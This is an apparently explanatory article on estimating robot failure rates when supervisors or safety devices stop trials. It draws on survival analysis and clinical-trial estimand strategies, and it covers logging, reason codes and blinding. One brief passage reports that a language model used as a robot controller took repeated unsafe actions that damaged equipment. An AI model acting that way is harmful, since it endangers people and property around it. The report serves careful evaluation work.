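# Counting human interventions in robot trials as failures, successes or censored observations

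## What a human stop hides in a robot trial

Engineers estimate how often a robot fails by giving it the same task many times and counting the failures. In each attempt, or trial, the policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) runs on its own until the robot finishes the task, something goes wrong or time runs out. If 15 of 100 trials end with a dropped knife or a struck hand, the estimated failure rate is 15%.

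The arithmetic is this simple only when every trial runs to its end. Robots that work near people, or that can wreck their own hardware, often run under a human supervisor who can stop the robot or take control. An automatic safety device can do part of the same job. An intervention, or stop, is any act by a supervisor or such a device that ends the policy's control before the trial is over. Stops protect people and equipment, but they also prevent the trial from showing whether the robot would have failed.

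The supervised failure rate is the share of trials that end in failure when a supervisor is present and free to intervene. Anyone with the trial records can calculate it. The unsupervised failure rate, θ, is the share of trials that would end in failure if nobody could intervene. It includes would-be failures, the trials where someone intervened and the policy would otherwise have failed. The records alone do not identify these.

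### One supervised trial

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot arm would carry out dangerous instructions as readily as harmless ones. In one group of tasks, the arm had to hand an object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin. The experimenters shifted the objects by up to five centimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees between trials. The arm had at most 1,000 steps per trial, and a supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. The experimenters ran 100 trials of each instruction, and one experimenter labelled the outcomes from video.

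A policy trained only on harmless tasks completed the dangerous handover in 82 of the 100 trials. For the other 18, the experimenter could choose among three labels: the arm began the dangerous motion and stalled, it carried out part of the task, or it never engaged. There is no label for a trial that the supervisor stopped, so a reader cannot tell whether that happened in any of the 18 or, if it did, what the arm would have done next.

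*EndoRSI* (2026) counted emergency stops separately in a bench test of a robot that steers an endoscope. The robot had to push the tip of the instrument through a ten-millimetre hole in a piece of silicone, starting from five centimetres away. The policy alone drove the motors, and the operator could only end the attempt or hit the emergency stop. Each attempt was labelled a successful passage, a failure or an emergency stop, which are the three outcomes that matter in any supervised trial. The operator hit the emergency stop for an unsafe path, an abrupt advance or "imminent equipment contact". The last reason shows why a stop is hard to classify, because the operator intervened before the contact happened.

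How much a stop hides depends on when the supervisor acts. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm carried a kitchen cleaver to a basket while a hand lay on the direct path. The cleaver was silicone and the props included a half-body mannequin, so the operator could wait and stopped a run by hand only after harm had occurred. Such a stop hides little about whether the robot fails, though it may hide how much worse the harm would have become. No responsible supervisor would wait that long with a real blade and a real hand. Even the silicone-blade trials produced near misses, and the experimenters labeled a run "harm" if it did damage or probably would have done so without intervention. They chose not to separate the two cases because they considered it subjective to judge how close a run came to damage.

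Automatic devices raise the same problem. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tests in simulation and on real arms, a protective stop ends a real trial when the policy commands a motion beyond the arm's kinematic limits, roughly the range of movement that its joints allow. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, describe testing software with a series of "guards" that review each action before the robot performs it. A guard can trim an action, for instance by shortening a sudden large movement, and let the trial go on. It can also reject the action and abort the trial. Only the abort is a stop in the sense used here, since after a trimmed action the policy still has control. (The trimmed trial has a different problem: it shows how the policy behaves with the guard attached, which may be better than the policy would do alone.)

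### Three times, of which one is visible

It helps to think of every trial as having three times attached to it from the start.

- The failure time, *T*, is the minute at which the policy would fail if nobody intervened. In some trials the policy would never fail, and *T* is then infinite.
- The stop time, *C*, is the minute at which the supervisor or safety device would step in if the trial were still running. It too may be infinite.
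- The time limit, *L*, is the length that the experimenters have fixed in advance.

The trial ends at whichever of the three times comes first. The experimenter sees that time, min(*T*, *C*, *L*), and a label for what happened then. The experimenter knows *L* in advance but sees *T* or *C* only if it ends the trial. In this notation, θ is the share of trials in which *T* is no later than *L*.

Suppose a supervisor stops two trials at minute 6. In the first, the arm was drifting toward the mannequin and would have struck it at minute 8, so *C* is 6 and *T* is 8. In the second, the arm was taking an odd but harmless detour and would have finished the job, so *C* is 6 and *T* is infinite. The log records both trials as stopped at minute 6, so it doesn't show which one would have failed.

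Unseen times like these are an old idea in survival analysis. The textbook chapter *Topics in Survival Analysis* describes a machine that can break in several ways as having one "potential lifetime" for each, of which only the shortest is observed. To be certain of observing a particular one, an engineer would have to eliminate all the other causes of breakdown. In a robot trial, this would mean removing the supervisor and disconnecting the emergency stop, which the experimenters were unwilling to do.

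The stop time depends partly on the supervisor. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to step in, once per run, when they thought it was in difficulty. The runs were recordings with failure points built in, so everyone watched identical behaviour up to the moment they stepped in. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people of intermediate experience and the five experts, who tended to give the robot time to recover by itself. Only five experts took part, and helping a stuck robot in a tunnel is less urgent than protecting a hand from a knife, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other trials, though its direction probably does. Changing the supervisor changed *C* while *T* stayed fixed, and in a live trial it would have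 changed the same robot's record.

A stop also depends partly on the robot, since a competent supervisor reacts to what the robot is doing. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a supervisor who takes over when the policy is about to act incorrectly, and some systems automate that decision by requesting human help when the robot's situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. A supervisor with perfect foresight would stop every trial that was heading for failure and no others. If there were 25 such trials, the log would record 25 stops and no failures. An overcautious supervisor watching a robot that would have succeeded every time could produce the same log.

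### Unfinished lifetimes in a machine test

Engineers who test machine parts met a milder version of this problem long ago. Minitab's *What is censored data?*, a help page from a maker of statistical software, has an engineer run five fan belts. Three break, at 67, 76 and 104 hours. The other two are still turning when the engineer ends the test at 110 hours. The lifetimes of those two belts are right-censored, meaning that the engineer knows only that they exceed the value observed. (On a time axis drawn in the usual way, the unseen breakdown lies somewhere to the right.)

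An unfinished lifetime still provides information, and both obvious shortcuts waste some of it. Leaving out the two surviving belts gives an average life of about 82 hours, and treating them as if they broke at 110 hours gives about 93. Both figures are too low, because the first omits the longest-lived belts and the second counts them as having lasted less time than they really would. The error can be large when most units survive. *Reliability Analysis*, an introduction from the software maker JMP, uses an example of 100 simulated parts, of which only eight failed during observation. An analysis of all 100 predicts that about 2% will fail within five years (1,825 days), while an analysis of the eight failures alone predicts 10%. Failure times that fall before the end of observation tend to be shorter than failure times in general, so the two have different distributions, as *X-CAL* (2021),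 a paper on survival models, expresses in symbols.

Two further ideas come from the same kind of test. The hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among the units still running. At 67 hours one belt of five breaks, a hazard of 20%. At 76 hours it is one of the remaining four, or 25%, and at 104 hours one of the remaining three, or 33%. A single belt breaks each time, yet the hazard climbs, because it compares the breakages with the belts that are left to break. (In a test with many belts and finely measured times, the engineer would express the hazard per hour.)

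The survival curve plots the share of units that have not yet failed against time. For the belts, it starts at 100%, drops to 80% at 67 hours, 60% at 76 and 40% at 104, then stays level until 110, where it ends because nobody watched a belt after that. Each drop equals the hazard at that moment times the share that had not yet failed, so the hazard and the survival curve contain the same information. For a robot, the units are trials, and the curve gives the share of trials in which the policy has not yet failed. An unsupervised survival curve would give θ directly, as the share of trials that had failed by the time limit.

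The belt analogy is imperfect because the engineer stopped every belt at 110 hours, whatever its condition. A supervisor who stops the trials that look dangerous is much more like an engineer who removes any belt that has begun to fray. The belts that remain are the sound ones, and their long lives are poor evidence of how soon the frayed ones would have snapped. *Topics in Survival Analysis* makes the general point that observed breakdown times do not, as a rule, determine the potential lifetimes behind them unless those lifetimes are independent of one another. In robot trials, independence would mean that the time at which a supervisor would step in is unrelated to the time at which the policy would fail. That is unlikely, since a supervisor's job is to step in when the policy seems about to fail.

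### A hundred trials

In this invented example, a robot arm moves household objects on a table beside a mannequin. A trial fails if the arm drops an object or strikes the mannequin. A supervisor watches with an emergency stop. A trial that neither fails nor is stopped finishes at minute 10. Of 100 trials, 60 finish without failure, 15 fail, and the supervisor stops 25.

| Minute | Trials running just before | Failures | Stops | Finishes without failure |
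|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 95 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 65 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | | 15 | 25 | 60 |

For the 15 failures, *T* is on record. For the 60 finishes, the experimenters know that *T* is later than minute 10. Strictly speaking these trials are right-censored too, like the belts at 110 hours, but the censoring does no damage, because θ concerns only the first ten minutes and the answer for those ten minutes is complete. (Some protocols treat the clock differently. In *PEAfowl* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, a robot that has not done its task within two minutes has failed. Here the clock running out is good news.)

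The outcomes of the 25 trials that the supervisor stopped are unknown. Ten were stopped with seven minutes left, ten with four minutes left and five with one minute left, so 115 minutes of planned operation never took place. The outcomes are not equally uncertain, because a policy has more opportunity to fail in seven minutes than in one.

The supervised failure rate is 15%. The unsupervised rate, θ, could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the stopped trials would have failed, to 40%, if all of them would have. These figures also carry sampling error, since another hundred trials would give somewhat different counts. More trials would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the range. Ten thousand trials in the same proportions would still fit any θ from 15% to 40%, so deciding which value to believe requires grounds beyond these counts.

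In *EndoRSI*, the experimenters halted one series of attempts after 16 emergency stops in a row. If every attempt ends in a stop, the outcomes alone can't show what share would have failed without intervention, which could be anything from zero to 100%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of the language model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, the experimenters broke off the planned hardware tests after repeated unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment. They describe the trials they kept as a selective sample that cannot establish the model's general reliability in the real world.

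A supervisor may stop a robot too early or too late. Early stops can happen because protecting a hand means acting on the first signs of danger, before anyone can know whether the robot would have corrected itself. If the trial would have gone on without failure, the stop is called a precautionary stop. Late stops can happen because people need time to react and cannot see everything, as an operator conceded in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions. A late stop begins too late to prevent the failure but reduces its harm, so the recorded accident is milder than the one the policy would have caused alone.

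## Decide which failure rate you need and record the stops to fit

When a supervisor can intervene, a robot's "failure rate" can mean several things. In the 100 example trials, harm occurred in 15% with the supervisor present, and the policy failed or needed a stop in 40%. Both rates are simple counts, and either could reasonably be of interest. For θ, the failure rate if nobody could intervene, they give only the lower and upper bounds.

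A laboratory that intends to keep its supervisor needs the rate of harm with the supervisor present. That rate describes the policy and the supervisor together, so it could change with a new or tired supervisor. A manager deciding how many robots one person can watch needs to know how often each robot takes up that person's attention. A needless stop takes up as much attention as a necessary one, so the share of trials completed without help is the better guide. A company about to withdraw its supervisor needs θ. The 15% figure leaves out every accident that the supervisor prevented, and the 40% figure may include many false alarms.

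Failure rates with and without an operator can differ widely. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a pen in a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and seat a cable in two clips. While they collected training data, an operator watched every attempt and took over when the policy went wrong. Operator and policy together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. Without help, the final policies completed 76% of the pen trials, 72% of the nut trials and 34% of the cable trials. The comparison is loose because the assisted attempts used earlier versions of the policies and deliberately included difficult starting positions. Still, anyone who relied on the 98% when deciding to withdraw the operator would greatly overestimate how often the robot succeeds alone.

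### A guideline for interrupted medical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient stops taking a drug partway through a trial or starts taking another one. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, addressed it in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). Its central term is the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number.

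ICH wants researchers to settle these in order, starting from the purpose of the trial, and warns them against letting the available data or a favourite method determine the estimand. Robot evaluators can easily work in the reverse order. Someone divides the total in the log's failure column by 100 and reports the result as "the failure rate" before anyone has decided which failure rate the trial should measure.

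An estimand in this scheme specifies the treatment, the population, the outcome variable and the way of summarising that variable. In the running example, θ is the share of trials, with objects placed as they were in these 100, in which this policy would drop an object or strike the mannequin within ten minutes if nobody could intervene. The definition includes object placement because failure rates can depend heavily on starting position. In one of the simulated tasks that Ankile and colleagues studied, a policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of its failures. It failed about half the time from those positions and about one time in a hundred from the rest. If supervised trials started from hard positions and unsupervised trials from easy ones, their failure rates would differ even if the supervisor had no effect.

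In clinical trials, an intercurrent event is one that happens after treatment has begun and affects either how the measurements can be interpreted or whether they exist. Extra medication makes a patient's later blood pressure harder to interpret, while death means that there is no later blood pressure. A robot stop can have either effect. If the supervisor straightens an object and hands control back, the trial continues and has an outcome, though an ambiguous one. If the emergency stop ends the trial, there is no further policy behavior to measure.

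ICH describes five strategies for such events, each of which answers a different question. It wrote them for patients. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the wider framework to machine learning and made the handling of data problems, such as missing labels, an explicit part of the estimand. Their worked examples concern house prices, photographs of faces and language models. The application of the five strategies to robot stops below is an analogy, and it fits some of them better than others. (Estimands are not universal even in medicine. The group that updated the CONSORT rules for reporting randomised trials reached no consensus on including them, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.)

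### The five strategies applied to a robot stop

Under a **treatment policy** strategy, researchers use the patient's final outcome whether or not the intercurrent event happened. If some patients took extra medication, the treatment under study becomes "this drug, plus other medication as required". For a robot, the supervisor becomes part of the system being tested, and the result is the supervised failure rate of 15%.

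Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials Topics requiring clarification*, complain that ICH defines this strategy in two conflicting ways, calling the event irrelevant in one paragraph and part of the treatment in the next. Only the second definition makes sense for robots, because a supervisor who prevents accidents changes the number of accidents. ICH also rules the strategy out for terminal events such as death, after which there is nothing left to measure. Whether an emergency stop is terminal in this sense depends on the outcome of interest. An arm that stays halted hits nobody, so "no harm by minute 10" is a real observation, but nobody observed whether the arm would have put the cup on the shelf.

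Under the **composite variable** strategy, the intercurrent event becomes part of the outcome. In ICH's example, a patient stops taking a drug because of its toxicity, and researchers may count that as a treatment failure. In the running example, the rate of "failure or stop" is 40%. Some robot evaluators already use this kind of rule. In *PEAfowl*, a trial fails if the robot needs manual correction or if someone has to rescue the scene before the trial ends.

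With a composite outcome, nobody has to guess what would have happened next, but the result is hard to interpret. ICH asks that the score for an event reflect how bad it is for the patient, so death may need a different score from giving up the drug. A robot composite that gives a struck hand and a needless stop the same weight goes against that advice. A more anxious supervisor would also raise the composite rate without any change in the policy.

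**Hypothetical.** The question is what would have happened without the intercurrent event, and θ is an answer to a question of this kind. ICH asks researchers to spell out the scenario because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the supervisor had not stopped the robot" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the supervisor was absent, which is the scenario θ refers to, and an arm drifting toward the mannequin would have kept drifting. It could also mean that the supervisor was present but unconcerned, in which case the arm must have been behaving differently and the figure would describe a better policy than the one on trial.

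Other details of the scenario also matter. A company may remove the person but keep an automatic force limit. Stops by that device are then part of the system the company will run. Bystanders may keep their hands further away if they know nobody is holding the emergency stop.

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object that some hypothetical scenarios never occur. Doctors do not withhold an available rescue medication from patients who need it, so an estimate of what would happen if they did doesn't help anyone choose a treatment. Hernán and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the target trial, the randomised trial that would answer the question directly, and then ask how well the data can substitute for it. For θ, the target trial would run the same policy on the same tasks with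 no supervisor and no emergency stop. That may be too dangerous in a laboratory, but a company that withdraws its supervisor will be operating the robot around customers under very similar conditions, so the objection about relevance has little force here.

Their objection about estimation is stronger. To estimate how patients would have done if they had stayed on a drug, an analyst needs comparable patients who did stay on it, and there are none if nearly everyone who does badly stops taking it. Like the engineer who removes every fraying belt, a vigilant supervisor who stops every trial that is going badly leaves no comparable trials that continued.

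**While on treatment.** This strategy counts only what happens before the intercurrent event. In the running example, the policy was in control for 810 minutes and failed 15 times, or about 1.9 times per 100 minutes. Hernán and colleagues regard this strategy as an instruction for handling data, with no clear estimand behind it. The robot example supports their view, because the rate correctly summarizes the 810 minutes but extends to the 115 minutes that the stops cancelled only if the risk in those minutes would have been the same.

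A **principal stratum** analysis covers only a subgroup whose members would all react in a certain way to the treatments, such as patients who would tolerate either of two drugs. With two robot policies, the subgroup might be the starting positions from which the supervisor would stop neither. Hernán and colleagues see little use in such groups because nobody can identify their members when each patient is observed on only one drug. Robot experimenters are somewhat better placed, since they can put the objects back and run the second policy from the same position, but policies and supervisors don't always behave the same way twice. Discarding the stopped trials doesn't isolate the subgroup, because each policy would lose a different set of trials and the remaining ones would not be comparable.

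### Give every stop a reason

ICH does not require one strategy for every kind of event. Patients may give up a drug because it makes them ill or because it does nothing for them, and researchers can treat the two differently, provided that they recorded the reason. Some robot experimenters already work this way. In *WildOS* (2026), a study of a robot that searches for objects outdoors, the operator stepped in when the robot had come no nearer its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a ten-metre radius. The operator drove it about five metres along the right path and handed back control, and the run continued. If the operator had to stop the robot to prevent a collision, however, the run was a failure. In ICH's terms, help for a stuck robot falls under a treatment-policy strategy and a collision stop under a composite one. (No run failed in that experiment.)

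A lab needs a set of codes before it can apply different rules to different stops. Six will cover most trials.

| Code | What the coder looks for | Harm with the supervisor present | Completion without help | Failure if nobody could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged precautionary | No failure developing; the supervisor acted on unease or a standing rule | No harm | Not completed | Unknown |
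| Reactive | A particular failure developing, such as an object slipping from the gripper | No harm, unless the stop came late | Not completed | Unknown, but probably more often a failure |
| After the failure | Object already dropped or mannequin already struck | Harm | Not completed | Failure |
| Automatic | A safety device ended the trial | No harm, unless the stop came late | Not completed | Unknown |
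| Administrative | Flat battery, end of shift | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Accidental | Someone knocked the button or disturbed the scene | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The code includes the word "judged" because nobody saw the rest of the trial, so the coder can record only that no failure seemed to be coming. Some of these trials would have failed if they had continued, and some of the reactive stops interrupted a policy that was about to correct itself. The codes sort the stops by how much danger was visible, so they are useful evidence about θ but don't measure it.

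A reactive stop may also come too late. If the supervisor hits the button as the arm swings toward the mannequin and the arm still strikes it, though more gently, the trial is a failure, and the log should record both the failure and the late stop. All 25 stops in the running example came before any failure.

Existing schemes tend to be most detailed for cases where something has visibly gone wrong. In *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a study of industrial robot arms, the experimenters recorded an intervention when the robot had collided with something, was stuck in repeated motion, or had left the scene in a state from which the policy could not recover. None of these criteria covers a supervisor who acts before anything has gone wrong, which is the main difficulty in estimating θ.

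The log should record which device triggered each automatic stop and why. *SEAR* (2026), a study in which AI agents developed policies for a robot, identified the check that ended progress in every failed or partly successful run. Some runs had met a physical impossibility. Others were stopped by the surrounding software, through its safety guard, motion planner, joint limits or step limit. The rest were stopped by a restrictive rule that the agent had written into its own policy. These last stops are not interventions, because the policy ended its own progress. Most of the other stops were rejections of poses that the policies had chosen, so even a stop by a fixed rule can result from the policy's choices. An advantage of automatic stops over human ones is that an analyst can know exactly what triggered them if the log includes the sensor reading and the threshold.

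It is usually best to rerun a trial that stopped for an administrative or accidental reason. ICH treats the planned end of a study as a source of missing data, separate from intercurrent events, because it is unrelated to how the patient was doing. The end of a supervisor's shift is similar. If two of the 25 stops had been caused by flat batteries, leaving out those trials would lower the composite rate from 40% to 39% (38 of 98 trials). The change could be much larger in a lab where batteries often ran flat.

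The administrative code can also hide stops that the policy helped cause. ICH points out that a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have left because the drug was not working. Similarly, a battery may run flat because the policy wasted nine minutes on a cup, or a supervisor may decide that the shift is over because the trial was clearly failing. The coder should check the recording before classifying such stops as administrative.

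### What to log

Each stop has two times, when the supervisor pressed the button and when the arm came to rest, and the arm can still do damage between them. The time of any failure needs its own entry, because a trial in which the arm dropped a cup at minute 5 and the supervisor stopped it at minute 6 is a failure at minute 5.

Logging the robot's position, speed and direction helps to distinguish stops that otherwise look identical. In the previous section, the supervisor stopped two trials at minute 6, one as the arm drifted toward the mannequin and the other as the arm took a harmless detour. The log might show that the first arm was 40 centimetres from the mannequin and approaching at 20 centimetres a minute, on course to touch it at minute 8, while the second was at the same distance but moving away. The first trial wouldn't necessarily have failed, since the policy might have turned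 the arm in time, but failure would be much more likely there than in the second.

The trigger is best recorded in the supervisor's own words, straight after the trial. When Jiang and colleagues asked participants why they had stepped in, most described the robot's behaviour, such as stopping or failing to make progress, or obstacles such as walls and dead ends. One participant let the robot explore for a while, then took over because of "inefficient navigation". Another gave it a fixed time to resolve the problem itself. Such stops reflect impatience more than danger, and an analyst who counted them as near-accidents would overestimate θ. Because people differ so much in when and why they step in, the log should also identify the supervisor.

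The log should state whether the policy could have carried on from the state it was in when the supervisor took over. For example, a policy could in principle recover from tipping over a cup that is still within reach, but not from smashing it on the floor. The supervisor's actions after taking over are further evidence. Ankile and colleagues distinguish corrections that nudge a stuck or slightly misaligned robot from those that repair a real mistake, such as picking up an object that the policy has dropped. Having to pull the arm back from the mannequin suggests more strongly that the policy would have failed than letting the arm finish the same movement a little more slowly.

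If the policy regains control after being helped, the rest of the trial no longer shows what it would have done alone. This problem is central to *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a study of AI agents with randomly assigned interventions. An intervention can change what the agent does next and the situation it meets, and therefore the later occasions for intervening. A clean finish after help at minute 3 is therefore weak evidence that the policy would have finished by itself.

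That study records every point at which an intervention was possible, including those where none took place. Robot supervisors could similarly note when they reached for the stop button but held back. These near-stops show how alarming trials turn out when nobody intervenes, which a vigilant supervisor would otherwise prevent us from seeing by stopping them.

A failure rate per minute of autonomous operation should exclude time spent under human control. If a supervisor drives the arm for two minutes of a ten-minute trial, the policy has had only eight minutes in which to fail, and dividing its failures by ten makes it look safer than it is. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a small robot arm practise on its own, with one policy putting a cube into a tray and another taking it out. They compared a rule under which the robot asked for help only when the cube was out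 of reach with one under which it also asked after two failures in a row. The person helped between attempts, so these were not stops in the sense used here, but the same timing problem arises. They paused the session clock whenever someone was helping, which gave both rules the same amount of robot time per session, and logged the human time separately. They left out three earlier sessions that had run without the pause. The times reported in *WildOS*, by contrast, include the stretch that the operator drove. That is reasonable for measuring how long a mission takes with an operator on hand, but not for calculating a failure rate per minute of autonomous operation.

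Telrandhe and Sharma also split the human time by cause. The rule that asked for help after two failures used 10.4 seconds of human time per success, against 2.3 seconds for the simpler rule. Of the 10.4 seconds, 7.1 went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which could happen under either rule, 2.5 went on setting up, and 0.8 went on the extra requests. Without a record of causes, the researchers would have wrongly blamed the extra requests for the difference. The whole comparison rests on 51 minutes of robot time, and a single repair took 130 seconds, so the exact split would probably change in a longer test.

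### Hide the policy from the supervisor and the coder

Reason codes can be biased by what the coder hopes to find. A coder who knows which policy was running may call a movement a harmless detour when the lab's new policy makes it, but the start of a collision when the old policy does. If stops judged precautionary then count for less in the estimate of θ, the new policy looks safer because of who made it. The supervisor can introduce a similar bias earlier, because someone who distrusts a policy will watch it more closely and stop it sooner, which changes the stop times as well as their labels.

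Ankile and colleagues hid the identity of the policies from the operator during both data collection and evaluation. They mixed the starting positions for all the policies into one list and ran the policies under anonymous labels. Mixing them in a single session also spreads changes in lighting or motor temperature across all the policies. Such changes can drastically affect results. In one case they cite, a policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight, from identical starting conditions, after an unrelated change to the lab. This kind of blinding takes little extra work, though an experienced operator may still recognise a policy from the way it moves.

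Whoever codes a stop can work from video without knowing which policy was running, and preferably without seeing the footage after the stop, because watching the supervisor wrench the arm away would make almost any stop look necessary. What happened after the takeover still belongs in the log, as a separate entry. Having a second person code the same stops can show how much the labels depend on the coder. Disagreement is likely even on simpler judgments, such as how far an attempt got. Ankile and colleagues had an AI model label this from video without telling it which policy was in control. In a check of 19 pen-insertion attempts, it chose the same stage as a human reviewer in 12 and came within one stage in 18. The reason for a stop is harder to label than the pen's progress because it is partly in the supervisor's head and not fully visible in the video.

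Rules for excluding trials need the same protection, and the simplest way is to write them before anyone sees the results. Telrandhe and Sharma discarded two attempts that lasted less than two seconds because someone was still moving the cube by hand when the attempts began. That is a good reason, but both attempts came from the same session under the same rule, and they chose the two-second threshold after seeing them. They therefore reported the success rate under that rule both without the two attempts (66%) and with them (68%).

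*FailPoint-X* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot policies, screened 500 starting states with a main check that was fixed in advance and did not depend on the policies. Of these, 437 passed. Stops by an automatic guard counted as failures, but from some of the valid starts the guard stopped the robot almost immediately, whichever policy was running. *FailPoint-X* then replayed every start with no policy in control and found that 51 of the 437 were unstable by themselves. In those cases the guard was probably reacting to the scene, so a stop was closer to an accident than to a failure of the policy. A second analysis used only the other 386 starts to test whether the unstable ones had affected the results.

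### Run the evaluation without help where failure is cheap

Good records narrow the uncertainty about θ, but the direct way to measure it is to let the policy run without intervening. Ankile and colleagues evaluated the policies in separate runs without interventions, rather than counting the operator's interventions during data collection as failures. They gave four reasons. Separate runs let them test every policy from the same starting positions. They could also spread those positions evenly, whereas the positions for data collection leaned toward the hard ones. The separate runs also supplied training data and showed where the next round of collection should begin. The fourth reason bears directly on θ. Operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so some of their interventions interrupt attempts that would have succeeded, and counting these as failures inflates the failure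 rate.

An operator was still present during the evaluation and could end a run before its time limit of 40 to 57 seconds, depending on the task. An early stop counted as a failure only if the operator recorded that the robot had reached an unrecoverable state. This rule is stricter than counting every stop, because it requires a reason why the policy could no longer have succeeded. It still relies on the operator's judgement, but recognising an unrecoverable state, such as a pen that has rolled off the table and out of the robot's reach, is easier than predicting an accident.

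The approach suits pens, nuts and cables, where a failure takes a few seconds to tidy up. Nobody should run the unassisted trials with a real knife near a real hand. Some labs can replace the hand with a mannequin or the blade with silicone, as the experimenters in the cleaver trials did, and let most failures happen. A lab that can do neither will have to estimate θ from trials that somebody stopped.

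## Count stops as failures, as successes or not at all

A lab with only supervised trials can calculate a single failure rate from them in three simple ways. It can count every stop as a failure, count every stop as a success, or drop the stopped trials.

| Rule | Calculation | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops count as failures | (15 + 25) / 100 | 40% |
| Stops count as successes | 15 / 100 | 15% |
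| Stopped trials dropped | 15 / 75 | 20% |

Since the same 100 trials can yield any of these figures, a published failure rate means little unless the lab states its rule for counting stops. Often the rule is implicit in the definition of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as not completing the task, so a robot told to pick up a cup succeeds only once it has a firm grip. Taken literally, that definition would make every stop before the grip a failure, whatever the reason.

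*SEAR* also counted moves that the safety software refused as failures. When the task was to put a banana into a bowl, every complete failure in the final evaluation was a move that the software refused or the policy abandoned. No robot dropped the banana, set it down beside the bowl or knocked the bowl. That count is right for someone who wants the banana in the bowl, but it doesn't measure breakages, and there may have been none.

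### How far each rule misses

As estimates of θ, the three rules go wrong by amounts that depend on the supervisor. Let *r* be the share of would-be failures that the supervisor stops, and *f* the share of would-be successes that the supervisor stops. (Would-be failures here include the trials that did fail because nobody stopped them.) An ideal supervisor would have an *r* of 100% and an *f* of zero. Every trial then belongs in one of four cells:

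| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy would fail | θ*r* | θ(1 − *r*) |
| Policy would not fail | (1 − θ)*f* | (1 − θ)(1 − *f*) |

The log separates the two cells on the right, as failures and finishes, but lumps together the two on the left.

Counting stops as failures adds up every cell except the finishes:

θ*r* + θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*f* = θ + *f*(1 − θ)

The estimate is too high by *f*(1 − θ), the share of all trials that end in a precautionary stop. Ankile and colleagues evaluated their policies in separate runs to avoid this inflation.

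Counting stops as successes gives an estimated failure rate of θ(1 − *r*), which includes only the failures that nobody stopped. This estimate is too low by θ*r*, the share of all trials in which the supervisor prevented a failure.

Dropping the stopped trials leaves the right-hand column, and the estimate is the failures in it divided by its total:

θ(1 − *r*) / [θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)]

The direction of the error is easier to see in odds, the number of failures per success. The true odds are θ / (1 − θ). Among the trials that remain, the odds are

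θ / (1 − θ) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

Dropping the stopped trials therefore multiplies the true odds of failure by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*). That factor is below one whenever *r* exceeds *f*, so the estimated failure rate is too low whenever the supervisor stops bad trials more often than good ones, as any competent supervisor does. Dropping these trials therefore usually makes the robot look better than it is, and for a given *f* the bias grows as the supervisor gets better at spotting trouble.

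Suppose that 15 of the 25 stopped trials in the running example would have failed. Adding the 15 recorded failures gives 30 would-be failures, so θ is 30%. The supervisor stopped 15 of those 30, so *r* is 50%, and 10 of the 70 would-be successes, so *f* is 14.3%. The formulas then return the three figures in the first table. Counting stops as failures gives 30% + 14.3% × 70% = 40%, and counting them as successes gives 30% × 50% = 15%. Dropping the stopped trials gives 15% / (15% + 60%) = 20%, which understates θ by ten percentage points.

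If none of the 25 stopped trials would have failed, θ is 15%, *r* is zero, and *f* is 25 out of 85, or 29.4%. The supervisor stopped only trials that would have succeeded, so dropping them overstates θ by five points. The next table adds two more cases.

| Stopped trials that would have failed | θ | *r* | *f* | Error of 40% | Error of 15% | Error of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 15% | 0% | 29.4% | +25 points | none | +5 points |
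| 5 of 25 | 20% | 25% | 25% | +20 points | −5 points | none |
| 15 of 25 | 30% | 50% | 14.3% | +10 points | −15 points | −10 points |
| 25 of 25 | 40% | 62.5% | 0% | none | −25 points | −20 points |

Dropping the 25 stopped trials gives exactly the right failure rate if five of them would have failed. The supervisor would then have stopped a quarter of the trials that were going to fail and a quarter of those that were going to succeed, which is no better than picking trials at random.

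All four rows produce the same log. Its three shares add up to 100%, so only two are independent, which is too few to determine the three unknowns, θ, *r* and *f*.

### The same robot under a different supervisor

A change of supervisor can also change the estimated failure rate, even when the policy stays the same. Suppose that, in the case where θ is 30%, a more alert supervisor catches 80% of the would-be failures instead of 50%, with the same false-alarm rate. The estimate falls from 15% to 6% if stops count as successes, and from 20% to 9% if stopped trials are dropped. It stays at 40% if stops count as failures, because *r* does not appear in that formula.

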